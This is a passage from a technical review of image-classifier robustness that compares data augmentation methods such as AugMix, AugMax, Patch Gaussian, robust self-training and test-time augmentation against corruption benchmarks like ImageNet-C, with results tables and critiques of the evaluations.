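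| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.9 | 82.4 |
| AugMix | 74.3 | 77.1 |
| DeepAugment | 72.3 | 73.0 |
| AdversarialAugment, four networks | 73.2 | 75.0 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 71.6 | 70.1 |
| DeepAugment with AdversarialAugment, EDSR | 73.6 | 65.6 |
| All three methods, EDSR | 72.0 | 64.3 |
| All three methods, four networks | 69.3 | 62.9 |

On its own, AdversarialAugment had a higher mCE than DeepAugment, despite needing much more computation. Combining the two methods, with EDSR as AdversarialAugment's network, cut DeepAugment's mCE by over seven points and raised clean accuracy. Using all four networks reduced the mCE a little further but lowered clean accuracy by almost three points.

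There was less room for improvement on CIFAR-10-C, where DeepAugment with AugMix already had an average error of 7.99%. Adding AdversarialAugment reduced this to 7.83% and lowered clean accuracy by half a point. Two of the four image networks seriously harmed performance on these small images. With CAE alone, clean accuracy fell from 91.2% to 75.2%. Calian and colleagues suspect that CAE removes fine detail needed to classify images only 32 pixels wide. The similarity check did not prevent this loss, so a limit that suits one image network may be too loose for another.

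### AugMax and adversarial noise

AugMax has a much smaller search space. Like AugMix, it draws its chains of operations at random, but it replaces AugMix's random blending weights with the ones that raise the classifier's loss most. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) argue in *AugMax* that AugMix produces varied images but few difficult ones, while ordinary adversarial training produces difficult images with little variety.

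The search adjusts only these weights ($w$ and $m$ in the AugMix formula), within their usual limits, so the hardest image it can produce is a blend that AugMix could also have produced. The label is as reliable for this blend as for the output of the most distorted chain, and it needs no separate check. Each training step combines the losses on the clean image and the hardest image with a consistency loss.

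AugMax lowered the error of the best earlier methods by 3.0 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C, 3.5 on CIFAR-100-C, 1.8 on a corrupted TinyImageNet and 0.7 on ImageNet-C. On ImageNet, training took about 1.5 times as long as with AugMix, whereas traditional adversarial training takes about ten times as long. AugMax also changes the network's normalisation layers to rescale the internal signals from clean and hard images separately. The AugMax paper reports a relatively marginal improvement over AugMix without this change, so choosing harder blends accounts for only part of the gain.

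Rusak and colleagues, whose fixed Gaussian noise improved accuracy on many other corruptions, also developed adversarial noise training, in which the distribution of the noise shifts during training to raise the classifier's loss. Each image still receives a random draw, so worst-case selection applies to $\phi$, not to each individual $g$. The total size of the noise stays fixed to keep it from obscuring the image. Rusak and colleagues found that this method improved robustness more than fixed Gaussian noise did.

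### Choosing strengths by sensitivity

Gradient search requires computing how a small change in a transformation alters the image, which is hard for some distortions. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) avoid gradients by preparing a short list of transformation strengths beforehand. They trained networks to predict a car's steering angle from a camera image, using nine basic changes: blur, noise, lens distortion, and shifts in red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness.

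The levels of each change were chosen by measuring how fast the steering accuracy of a network trained on clean images fell as the change grew stronger. They are close together where accuracy fell quickly and further apart elsewhere. During training, the program repeatedly finds the level of each change that currently does most harm on validation images, and adds images altered at those nine levels to the clean ones. A last stage trains on clean images only, and stops if overall accuracy on clean and altered images starts to fall. Training never goes beyond the strongest level chosen for each change, and the brightness range excludes completely black images.

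The table shows the average change in steering accuracy, in percentage points, relative to a network trained without any of these methods. The unseen corruptions are motion blur, zoom blur, pixelation, JPEG compression, snow, frost and fog. MaxUp trains on the worst of several altered copies, whatever kind of change produced it.

| Training | Clean | Unseen corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| MaxUp | −7.8 | +5.5 |
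| AugMix | −5.2 | +8.9 |
| All levels of all nine changes | −0.4 | +7.9 |
| Worst level of each change | +0.9 | +9.1 |
| Worst level of each change, with a frequency branch | +2.1 | +13.8 |

Concentrating on the worst level gained only 1.2 points over using every level. The larger gain came from the frequency branch, an added part of the network that processes the image as a sum of waves. MaxUp did worst, probably because it reduces the variety of training images. If one kind of change is always the hardest, the network rarely trains on the others.

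Shen and colleagues also report an average error of 22.0% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 38.3% for AugMix. One of their networks reached 84.6% accuracy on the corrupted images, almost ten points above the 74.9% that Siedel and colleagues achieved four years later with a much more complex method, so the two evaluations probably differ in some important way.

*Sensitivity-Informed Augmentation for Robust Segmentation* (Zheng, Clements and colleagues, 2024) is a follow-up on segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. It measures the sensitivity again at four points during training, then samples the milder levels more often than the harsh ones, the opposite of worst-case selection. On clean street scenes, the average overlap between predicted and true regions was 71.8%, compared with 69.7% for uniform sampling. Under the ImageNet-C corruptions, the figures were 32.6% and 31.4%. These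 gains are useful but small, given that uniform sampling needs no sensitivity measurements.

### Twenty-four transformations

Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang (2021), in *Beyond Lp Norms*, compared random draws with worst-case selection. They used 24 transformations, including rotations, noise, blur, brightness changes, snow, clouds and fog. In testing, they tried 50 random strengths for each image and transformation, and counted the image as correct only if the network classified it correctly at the worst of them. Fixed limits on strength, such as 30° for rotation, kept the images recognisable.

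A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without any augmentation averaged 21.4% over the 24 tests. Training with one randomly chosen transformation per image, at a random strength, raised this to 50.0%. Clean accuracy rose from 68.4% to 71.8%, but this comparison overstates the method's benefit, because standard training normally includes random crops and flips and reaches about 76%.

On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a ResNet-18 trained on the worst of ten draws was about as accurate as the network trained on single draws, on both clean and transformed images, but needed six times as much computation. Single random draws were therefore good enough even for a worst-case test. During training, a network is shown each picture many times at different transformation strengths, so it probably encounters the hard versions anyway.

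Gradient search worked poorly for these transformations because the loss rises and falls irregularly as their strength changes, and a search that takes small steps gets stuck at a minor peak.

The rise to 50.0% was on the same 24 transformations that the network trained on, so it doesn't establish robustness to unforeseen corruptions. Sehwag and colleagues tested this by training networks on one transformation at a time. On ImageNet, accuracy on other transformations in the same group, such as other kinds of blur, improved by 6 to 20 points. Accuracy on transformations from different groups fell by a quarter of a point on average. This fits the idea that training helps mainly with corruptions that resemble the training transformations.

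### Learned snow and rain on traffic signs

In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a transformation that imitates weather. Their classifier sorts pictures of traffic signs, 32 pixels wide, into 14 classes. They trained it on 19,610 clear images from the CURE-TSR collection and tested it on snow and rain at five severities, with 3,334 images at each.

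To produce the weather, they used a neural network $G(x,z)$ that takes a clear image $x$ and a list of numbers $z$, and returns the same sign in bad weather. Different values of $z$ give different snow or rain. A severity setting limits how far $z$ may vary, which is what protects the label. They chose $z$ in three ways:

- One random draw for each image.
- The worst of ten random draws.
- Ten steps of gradient search, to find a $z$ that raises the classifier's loss.

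Hybrid methods that started the gradient search from a random draw or from the worst of ten needed more computation but brought no consistent benefit. Every method except clean-only training used each clear image together with an altered copy. The table gives accuracy at the highest test severity, averaged over five training runs.

| Training | Snow (%) | Rain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | Below 70 | 57.9 |
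| Adversarial training on pixels | Below 70 | 54.0 |
| AugMix | About 55 | 29.7 |
| Weather model at severity 5, random draw | 76.1 | 59.2 |
| Weather model at severity 5, worst of ten | 76.2 | 59.5 |
| Weather model at severity 5, gradient search | 75.8 | 62.8 |
| Weather model at severity 2, random draw | – | 66.1 |
| Weather model at severity 2, gradient search | – | 70.2 |

In snow, the three ways of choosing $z$ worked equally well. Random draws and gradient search did not differ significantly ($p=0.65$), so the extra computation did not help. In rain, gradient search did better, leading random draws by 4.1 points at training severity 2 ($p=0.016$, 95% confidence interval 1.0 to 7.2 points). The paper's abstract says that random draws involve no statistically significant loss of performance, but their accuracy in heavy rain was significantly lower.

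The training severity mattered more than the choice between gradient search and random draws. In the heaviest rain, lowering the severity from 5 to 2 improved gradient search by 7.4 points and random draws by 6.9. Random draws at severity 2 beat gradient search at severity 5. One possible reason is that the weather model at severity 5 hid so much of the sign that the label became unreliable. In the heaviest snow, the effect was reversed for some methods, which did two to three points better when trained at severity 5. A developer would therefore have to tune the severity limit separately for each kind of weather. The 70.2% figure is somewhat optimistic, because Martínez-Martínez and colleagues identified the better severity from the test results.

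Calibration followed a similar pattern. In the heaviest rain, AugMix had a calibration error of 54.6%, so it was usually confident and wrong. Training with the weather model at severity 5 gave an error of 20 to 22%. Training at severity 2 gave better calibration in mild weather.

The comparison with AugMix is uneven, however, because the weather model had already learned from the kind of snow or rain in the test, so these were not held-out corruptions for the classifiers that used it. AugMix had no such advantage, and Martínez-Martínez and colleagues also trained it without its consistency loss. Even so, it is surprising that AugMix scored 28 points lower in heavy rain than training on clean images alone. The classifier had only four layers and took very small images, so it may have lacked the capacity to fit AugMix's blends or lost details it needed to recognise a sign through rain.

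## Training methods that protect clean accuracy

Developers can reduce the drop in accuracy on clean images without changing their chosen transformations, by changing how the classifier trains on them. Some methods change the mix of images in each training step, and others change the loss function, the labels or the network. Which method helps depends on why clean accuracy fell.

### Clean copies in each batch

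The simplest protection is to include clean copies alongside the transformed images in every batch, the small group of images the network trains on at each step. The network still has to label sharp pictures, so fine detail stays useful. Clean copies also reduce the share of wrong labels in the data. In the earlier example of handwritten digits, the network mislabelled every 6 once more than a quarter of the images were upside down. If 30% are upside down, adding one clean copy of each image lowers the share to 15% and removes the problem. Rusak and colleagues left half of their ImageNet pictures free of noise and lost only 0.2 points of clean accuracy.

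Training on unaltered copies of images alongside altered ones can also lower clean accuracy. In *Does Data Augmentation Benefit from Split BatchNorms?*, Merchant, Zoph and Cubuk (2020) trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with two copies of every image, one altered by RandAugment and the other altered less or not at all. They averaged the losses on the two copies and kept separate normalisation settings for each (explained below). RandAugment alone gave a clean accuracy of 95.8%. Adding unaltered copies lowered this by 1.6 points, while adding flipped and cropped copies raised it by 0.1 points and adding copies altered by Cutout raised it by 0.5. The network probably memorised the unaltered images, which were the same in every pass.

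Accuracy was 96.1% without separate settings, so most of the gain from Cutout remained. Two RandAugment copies of each image gave 95.8%, no better than one, so the extra Cutout copy helped only because it was milder. Using two copies roughly doubles the computation in each training step.

### Separate normalisation

Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. For a signal $g(x)$, *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) gives the operation as

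$$\hat g(x) = \gamma\,\frac{g(x)-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta ,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the signal's mean and standard deviation, and training adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$. For predictions, the layer uses averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ collected during training, which may not suit clean images if the training images were all transformed.

Suppose a signal averages 6 on noisy images and 2 on clean ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the network is trained only on noisy images, the fraction in the formula is 0 for an average noisy image but −4 for an average clean one. For the clean image, the later layers therefore receive a value that was very rare in training.

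The remedy is to keep two sets of all four numbers, one for gently treated images and one for strongly transformed images, and to use the first set for predictions. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, this raised clean accuracy from 96.1% to 96.3%. Separating only $\mu$ and $\sigma$ gave no improvement, so the mismatch that motivated the method doesn't explain its benefit in this experiment. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* reports that separating either pair of numbers is enough, but its result is for adversarial training, which uses different images.

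The two-copy method helped more with Gaussian noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 gave 93.2% clean accuracy, compared with 93.8% for standard training. Adding Cutout copies and separate settings raised clean accuracy to 95.2%, slightly above the 94.9% for Cutout without noise, so the noise no longer visibly reduced it.

However, robustness can fall. With RandAugment, the average error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 15.9% to 19.1%. Merchant and colleagues recovered the robustness by averaging the predictions made with the two sets of settings, which takes two runs of the network per image. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 improved even without averaging, with clean accuracy rising from 77.6% to 77.9% and mCE falling from 70.8% to 69.2%.

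Developers can also correct the statistics after training if they have a few images from the conditions where they will use the classifier. Modas and colleagues averaged the stored statistics with those of eight unlabelled corrupted images, giving the stored statistics two-thirds of the weight. This raised PRIME's accuracy on corrupted ImageNet-100 images from 71.6% to 75.3%. When they adjusted the statistics using a single test image, clean accuracy was 85.7%, almost the same as the original 85.9%.

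### The consistency loss

The consistency loss in AugMix compares a network's predictions on one clean copy of an image and two transformed ones. If $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the predicted probabilities for the three copies and $M$ is their average, the total loss is

$$L(p_0,y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0,p_1,p_2), \qquad \mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{i=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,M), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,M)=\sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{M_c}.$$

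JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only if all three predictions agree. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021), which tests the same loss on vision transformers, reports that AugMix uses $\lambda = 12$.

In an invented example with two classes, cat and dog, the network is shown a picture of a cat. It gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the clean copy and 0.7 and 0.5 on the two transformed copies. The average prediction $M$ is (0.7, 0.3), and the three KL terms are 0.116, 0 and 0.087. Their mean, 0.068, is multiplied by 12 to give a penalty of 0.81. The ordinary loss on the clean copy is only $-\ln 0.9 = 0.11$, so most of the total loss comes from disagreement between the predictions. If the probabilities on the transformed copies had been 0.85 and 0.8, the penalty would have been 0.08.

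This loss offers some protection against wrong labels, because it compares only the clean copy with the label. The penalty also has an upper limit (0.64 before weighting, with two classes), whereas the ordinary loss can grow without bound when a ruined copy keeps its label. But the penalty still pushes the network to treat an upside-down 9 like an upright one, and it can reduce confidence on the clean copy as well as raise it on the others.

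Hendrycks and colleagues found that adding the loss to AugMix's blended images cut a Wide ResNet's error on CIFAR-100-C from 39.8% to 35.9%. Full AugMix also lowered the average clean error of four networks on CIFAR-10 from 5.4% to 5.1%, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the images.

PRIME's results on ImageNet-100 allow a more direct comparison and are less favourable. Adding the consistency loss raised corrupted accuracy from 68.8% to 71.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.1% to 85.9%. At these rates, it improves overall accuracy only if more than 30% of images are corrupted.

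It also requires more computation, since each training step processes three copies of every image. Hendrycks and colleagues found that two copies worked less well and that a fourth added little. Modas and colleagues report that training with AugMix takes 1.2 times as long, but this figure probably excludes the extra copies.

### Patch Gaussian

Patch Gaussian limits the loss of detail by adding noise only inside a random square. It lies between two older methods, becoming equivalent to adding noise to the whole image as the square grows, and approaching Cutout as the noise gets stronger, because nothing inside the square remains recognisable.

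Lopes and colleagues trained many networks with different noise strengths and square sizes. Stronger noise over the whole image made the networks more robust to noise but less accurate on clean images. Cutout improved clean accuracy but not robustness. With Patch Gaussian, stronger noise improved both. For each task, the researchers set a minimum clean accuracy and chose the settings of the network that was most robust to Gaussian noise while meeting that minimum.

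Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, so results without the three noise corruptions are a fairer measure. Lower figures in the table are better. The CIFAR-10-C figures are for a Wide ResNet and are relative to standard training. The ImageNet-C figures are mCE values for ResNet-50, calculated by dividing its error rates by AlexNet's.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C without noise | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise |
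|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 | 100 | 75.3 | 76.3 |
| Cutout | 100.2 | 95.3 | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Noise everywhere | 88.7 | 99.5 | 73.9 | 75.4 |
| Patch Gaussian | 79.7 | 85.8 | 71.4 | 73.6 |

Patch Gaussian was the most robust method on every measure, and in both networks it kept clean accuracy higher than ordinary noise did. It adds almost no computation, but Mintun and colleagues found that its benefit nearly vanishes on ImageNet-C-bar.

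### Less confident labels

If a strong transformation makes it unclear what an image shows, a developer can lower the confidence of its label. For example, the network's training target might be an 80% probability of "goldfinch" instead of 100%, with the remaining 20% spread over the other classes. Researchers first applied this method to random crops, and it let them crop more aggressively without overfitting.

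Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, extended it to other transformations. One of their rules sets the confidence to

$$1 - \phi^{k}\,(1-p_{\min}),$$

where $\phi$ is the transformation's strength on a scale from 0 to 1, $p_{\min}$ is the lowest confidence allowed, and $k$ sets the shape of the curve. With $k=2$ and $p_{\min}=0.7$, a half-strength rotation has a confidence of 92.5% and a full-strength one 70%. They also based the curves on how well people recognise distorted pictures, and on the accuracy of a network that had not trained on the transformations.

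Softer labels usually helped when training used one kind of transformation. For Random Erasing, which blanks out part of the image, the benefit grew as the erased areas became larger and more frequent. The benefit disappeared with TrivialAugment, which uses 14 operations. The table gives average accuracies over five runs of a Wide ResNet trained with TrivialAugment.

| Labels | CIFAR-100, clean (%) | CIFAR-100, corrupted (%) | TinyImageNet, clean (%) | TinyImageNet, corrupted (%) |
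|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full confidence | 80.2 | 62.6 | 65.4 | 31.0 |
| Same reduction for every image | 80.3 | 63.3 | 65.5 | 32.6 |
| Reduced with strength, to 70% at most | 80.4 | 62.4 | 65.1 | 30.4 |
| Reduced with strength, down to chance | 79.7 | 60.0 | 64.0 | 26.4 |

None of the improvements exceeded the variation between runs, and the most aggressive rule clearly reduced robustness. When Siedel and colleagues added TrivialAugment's operations one by one, the gains shrank and then became losses. Restricting softer labels to the three operations that benefited most didn't help either. They recommend the method only when one kind of transformation dominates training. The method needs hardly any extra computation, but someone has to choose a curve for each operation.

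### Robust self-training

Robust self-training addresses the losses that occur even when every label is correct, as in the earlier example where an extra data point led a linear model to a worse solution. It uses unlabelled images, which are often easy to collect:

1. Train a standard network on the labelled images.
2. Use that network to label the unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network on both sets, including transformed copies.

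The new network learns to handle the transformations while staying close to the standard network's predictions on ordinary images. The linear example shows why this helps. Fitting the extra point required $w_1+w_2=1$, and choosing the smallest weights that satisfied this raised the error from 1 to 2.75.

With unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training instead picks the weights whose predictions differ least from the standard model's. That model's weights were (0, 0) and the inputs had variances of 1 and 10, so the method minimises

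$$1\cdot w_1^2 + 10\cdot w_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad w_1+w_2=1 .$$

The solution is $(10/11,\ 1/11)$, close to the true weights of (1, 0), and its error is $(1/11)^2 + 10\,(1/11)^2 = 1/11$, or about 0.09. The unlabelled data show that the second input varies more, so an error in its weight adds more to the total error.

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in linear regression with exact labels and unlimited unlabelled data, this method never increases the clean error. It also makes the error on the worst permitted transformation equal to the clean error. These guarantees do not extend to deep networks.

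In CIFAR-10 experiments, robust self-training added 500,000 unlabelled images to the training data. With random rotations and shifts, clean accuracy rose from 95.1% to 95.8%, and accuracy on the worst rotation and shift of each image rose from 67.7% to 70.9%. Adversarial training was a harder test because, unlike random rotations, it had lowered clean accuracy. Robust self-training raised its clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8%. That is still 3.4 points below a standard network trained without the unlabelled images (95.2%) and 4.6 points below one trained with them (96.4%). The second comparison is fairer because both networks used the extra images.

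These tests did not include fog, blur or the other ImageNet-C corruptions, but *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) provides some evidence on them. It also trains a new network on images labelled by an earlier one, adding noise during training. This raised clean accuracy on ImageNet by 2.9 points, to 88.4%, and improved results on ImageNet-C. Both versions require a second training run and many more images.

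### Averaging the weights of two networks

Another possibility is to combine a network that is accurate on clean images with one that is robust. Running both and averaging their predictions doubles the computation for each image. Averaging their parameters avoids this:

$$\theta = (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{clean}} + a\,\theta_{\text{transformed}} .$$

A developer can try several values of $a$ on validation images without further training. If the outputs change almost linearly between the two sets of parameters, the combined network's predictions are roughly the average of the two networks' predictions. The change is more likely to be close to linear when both networks started from the same pretrained network and stayed close to it. In networks with different random starts, the same filter might detect stripes in one and edges in the other, and averaging them could produce a filter that detects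 neither well.

The best supporting evidence is indirect. Merchant and colleagues got good results on both clean and corrupted images by averaging predictions from two sets of normalisation settings. They leave open how to get the same benefit from a single run. Averaging the parameters might work, but their results don't establish that.

### Changing or repairing the network

*Suppress and Diversify* presents a method that alters a network's first layer early in training. It measures how much each filter's output changes when images have altered contrast and added noise. It then keeps the more stable half of the filters and replaces the others with flipped, transposed or shuffled copies of the stable ones. The measurements add only about 0.01% to the time a pass through the data takes.

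For a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, this lowered the mCE from 72.8% to 68.1% but also lowered clean accuracy from 76.2% to 74.9%. Results with TrivialAugment were similar. The paper reports a consistent trade-off, although on ImageNet-100 clean accuracy rose slightly in three small networks with newer designs and by 1.8 points in a fourth. Contrast and noise are also among the test corruptions, so the filters were not chosen independently of the benchmark.

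To recover the lost accuracy, the paper's method keeps both the original and the altered network and switches between them based on the strength of the first layer's output. With AugMix, this restored clean accuracy to 76.2%. The main results include the switch's accuracy only on clean images, so they don't show how often it would send a foggy image to the less robust network.

Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *AR2*, repair a network after training. Their method uses class activation maps, which show how much each part of an image contributes to a given label. Corruption often shifts or breaks up these maps. AR2 keeps a frozen copy of the original network and trains a second copy to match its maps:

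$$\sum_c \Big[\|M_c(x;\theta)-M_c(x;\theta_{\text{ref}})\|^2 + \alpha\,\|M_c(x';\theta)-M_c(x;\theta_{\text{ref}})\|^2\Big].$$

$M_c$ is the map for class $c$, $x$ is a clean image and $x'$ is its corrupted version. The first term preserves the network's behaviour on clean images, and the second makes it use the same parts of the corrupted image as in the clean one. AR2 alternates this step with ordinary training on clean and corrupted images.

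On ImageNet, AR2 reached an mCE of 54.0%, compared with 64.1% for AugMix. Its clean error was at most 24.5%, compared with 22.4% for AugMix and 23.9% for the network before repair. However, AR2's mCE combines the scores of 15 separate ResNet-50s, each of which Zhang and colleagues repaired using the same corruption it was tested on. No corruption was held out, and a user would need to know which corruption affects each image to choose the right network. AugMix did better than AR2 on Gaussian noise, shot noise and defocus blur without training on any of them.

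In 138 of 210 combinations, repairing one corruption left the error on another the same or lower, and in the rest the corruption error rose by only 0.84 points on average. Zhang and colleagues report that ordinary training alone barely improved robustness on CIFAR-10-C. This is surprising because networks usually do well on corruptions they have trained on. The comparison may therefore exaggerate the value of matching the maps.

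### Which methods removed the loss

The next table compares clean accuracy in per cent under standard training, with transformations alone, and with the added method. For Patch Gaussian, the middle column gives accuracy with noise over the whole image.

| Method | Dataset and network | Standard | Transformations alone | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch Gaussian | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-28-10 | 96.2 | 94.1 | 96.6 |
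| Cutout copies and separate normalisation, with noise | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-28-2 | 93.8 | 93.2 | 95.2 |
| Patch Gaussian | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.4 | 75.6 | 76.0 |
| Robust self-training, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.2 | 87.3 | 91.8 |
| Consistency loss, with PRIME | ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 | 88.0 | 87.1 | 85.9 |
| *Suppress and Diversify*, with AugMix | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 75.7 | 76.2 | 74.9 |
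| AR2 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.1 | – | 75.5 to 76.2 |

Only the methods in the first two rows completely removed the loss of clean accuracy. Both were used with Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, where blanking out or disturbing part of an image is useful in itself because the dataset is small. On ImageNet, Patch Gaussian recovered half of ResNet-50's loss. Robust self-training recovered more than half of a much larger loss, but that loss came from adversarial training, which lowers clean accuracy far more than most random transformations do.

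A method's success on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that it will protect clean accuracy on ImageNet. In tests by Calian and colleagues, AugMix raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.2% to 96.1% but slightly lowered it on reduced-size ImageNet pictures. Losses on ImageNet are often below one percentage point, so researchers would need repeated training runs to tell whether a method had removed such a loss or only reduced it.

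## Applying random transformations at prediction time

Developers can also use random transformations after training by running the classifier on several altered copies of an image and combining the predictions. Researchers call this test-time augmentation.

### Averaging and voting

Combining several predictions can correct an error or create one. In the invented examples below, the classifier chooses between two bird species. Each number is the probability it gives to the correct species, so a prediction is correct when the number is above 0.5.

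| Picture | Unaltered image | Five altered copies | Average | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfinch in fog | 0.45 | 0.62, 0.58, 0.40, 0.71, 0.54 | 0.57 | Corrects an error |
| Sparrow in clear light | 0.80 | 0.35, 0.42, 0.75, 0.30, 0.48 | 0.46 | Creates an error |

Fog has lowered the classifier's probability for the goldfinch to just below one half, and most of the transformations happen to raise it above one half again. The sparrow differs from the competing class only in its fine streaks, which four of the five transformed copies have lost.

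A majority vote gives the same two results, by four copies to one each time. The two rules can disagree, however. If three copies assign the correct label probabilities of 0.95, 0.45 and 0.45, averaging gives 0.62 and the right answer, but the vote goes two to one against it. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, compared the rules on heavily transformed images, found that majority voting had poor clean accuracy, and averaged the probabilities instead.

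Adding copies makes the majority vote less random, but it improves accuracy only on images that the classifier labels correctly under most of the transformations. If a random copy of an image has a 60% chance of getting the correct label, a majority of five copies is right 68% of the time, and a majority of thousands is almost always right. If the chance is 40%, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time, and a majority of thousands almost never is.

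Averaging predictions over transformed copies of an image corrects some errors and creates others. *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (2020) counts both, then learns a weight for each transformation so that harmful ones count for less. This raised accuracy by up to 2.5%.

### Choosing transformations for each image

One transformation distribution is unlikely to suit every image, since a foggy picture may need more contrast and a blurred one more sharpness. *Learning Instance-Specific Augmentations by Capturing Local Invariances* (2022) presents InstaAug, which learns a separate distribution for each image, draws several transformations from it and averages the classifier's outputs. A developer who wants InstaAug only for prediction can keep the classifier fixed, so training takes less compute.

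Other methods choose the transformation by calculation instead of at random. In *Dynamic Test-Time Augmentation via Differentiable Functions*, Enomoto, Busto and Eda (2022) describe and retest one such method, which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2020. A small network, the loss predictor, estimates the classifier's loss on the image under 12 options: no change, two rotations, two zooms, two colour changes, automatic contrast and four levels of sharpness. The classifier then receives the version with the lowest predicted loss.

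Enomoto and colleagues' own method, DynTTA, blends many versions instead of picking one. Its network outputs a strength $m_k$ and a weight $w_k$ for each operation $O_k$, and the classifier receives the single image

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{k} w_k\, O_k(x, m_k), \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1 .$$

DynTTA blends images much as AugMix does, but its weights depend on the image and are chosen to help the classifier. The classifier runs only once, so there is no vote among predictions. DynTTA trains by gradient descent on the classifier's loss while the classifier stays fixed. One of its 14 operations is URIE, a separate neural network that repairs damaged images.

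Enomoto and colleagues tested these methods in two settings. In the first, they trained the methods on the 15 standard corruptions and tested them on the four extra ones. This test is easy because two of those four closely resemble training corruptions. In the second, they trained the methods on images altered by AugMix and DeepAugment and tested them on all 19 corruptions. The table gives accuracy in per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

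| Added before the classifier | Clean, first setting | Corrupted, first setting | Clean, second setting | Corrupted, second setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.1 | 45.1 | 76.1 | 39.6 |
| Loss predictor | 76.1 | 46.0 | 76.1 | 40.3 |
| URIE alone | 74.6 | 49.1 | 74.7 | 44.2 |
| DynTTA | 75.9 | 50.6 | 76.0 | 44.9 |

The loss predictor did not lower accuracy here but barely raised it, and on DeiT, a vision transformer, it lowered accuracy on both clean and corrupted images. DynTTA gained over five points on corrupted images with almost no loss of clean accuracy. URIE alone lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points, apparently because it alters every image by about the same amount, including clean ones. DynTTA changes clean images very little and badly corrupted ones much more.

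Much of DynTTA's gain comes from its larger set of operations. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs, it raised accuracy in the first setting from 48.4% to 58.0%, while a version limited to the kinds of operation the loss predictor uses reached only 52.2%. URIE, a network trained to repair images, was one of the most useful additions, so a good part of the benefit comes from learned repair rather than from ordinary rotations or contrast changes.

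Training the classifier on random transformations helps far more than applying them at prediction time. On CUB in the second setting, DynTTA raised a standard ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images from 48.6% to 52.0%. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix reached 61.8% without transformations at prediction time, and adding DynTTA raised this only to 62.4%. DynTTA is therefore most useful when the classifier cannot be retrained. It needs about 1.7 times the computation of ResNet-50 alone when a small network chooses the operations, which is much less than averaging ten copies requires.

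DynTTA still needs a limit on the strength of each operation. Enomoto and colleagues multiplied their standard limits by 0.5 and by 1.5, which changed the largest rotation from 30° to 15° or 45°. The wider range helped with large changes in appearance. In the second setting, it raised accuracy on stylised bird pictures by 0.34 points, to 18.5%. It lowered clean accuracy by 0.32 points in the first setting and by 0.04 points in the second. The narrow range was best for ordinary corruptions in both settings.

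These differences are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for its averages over three runs. In the second setting, both the narrower and the wider range did better on corruptions than the standard one, probably by chance or because the standard range was poorly chosen.

Enomoto and colleagues also used DynTTA to choose transformations for training. They reasoned that if DynTTA tends to smooth images from a new source, those images probably contain too much fine detail, so the classifier should train on images with more of it. On PACS, the collection of objects in different styles, they ran DynTTA on a small sample from the new style and added the opposites of the four operations it used most to AugMix's usual nine. A ResNet-50 retrained this way averaged 62.1%, compared with 58.6% for AugMix with 13 standard operations and 55.7% without retraining. The method needs images from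 the conditions of use, but not their labels.

### Long chains of random transformations

Some of the strongest prediction-time transformations come from defences against deliberate attacks. The best known is the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which Raff and colleagues introduced in 2019. It applies a long chain of operations to each image in random order, on the theory that an attacker cannot prepare for all of them. Stronger tests have since shown that such defences protect much less than was claimed, but they still show how very strong random transformations affect clean accuracy.

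In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) applied BaRT to CIFAR-10. With ten transformations, clean accuracy fell by more than 40 percentage points, to about 48%, even though the network had trained on transformed images. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, eight transformations lowered clean accuracy by about 21 points, to 72%. Mahmood and colleagues conclude that developers have to choose the transformations separately for each dataset.

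These transformations seem to reduce clean accuracy less on larger images. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and reached 88.1% clean accuracy, also with ten transformations. Image size may not be the only reason, because their network had first trained on ImageNet and their list of operations was different. But a CIFAR-10 picture has only 1,024 pixels, and a few rounds of blurring, noise and compression remove most of its detail.

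Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best possible defence of this kind. For each altered copy, their program randomly chooses the types of operation, whether to apply each one, and how strongly. Each of the 33 types has its own probability and strength range, which gives up to 66 settings, plus the length of the chain. They used Bayesian optimisation to tune only the strength or only the probability of each operation, which left at most 33 settings, still many more than the method usually handles well.

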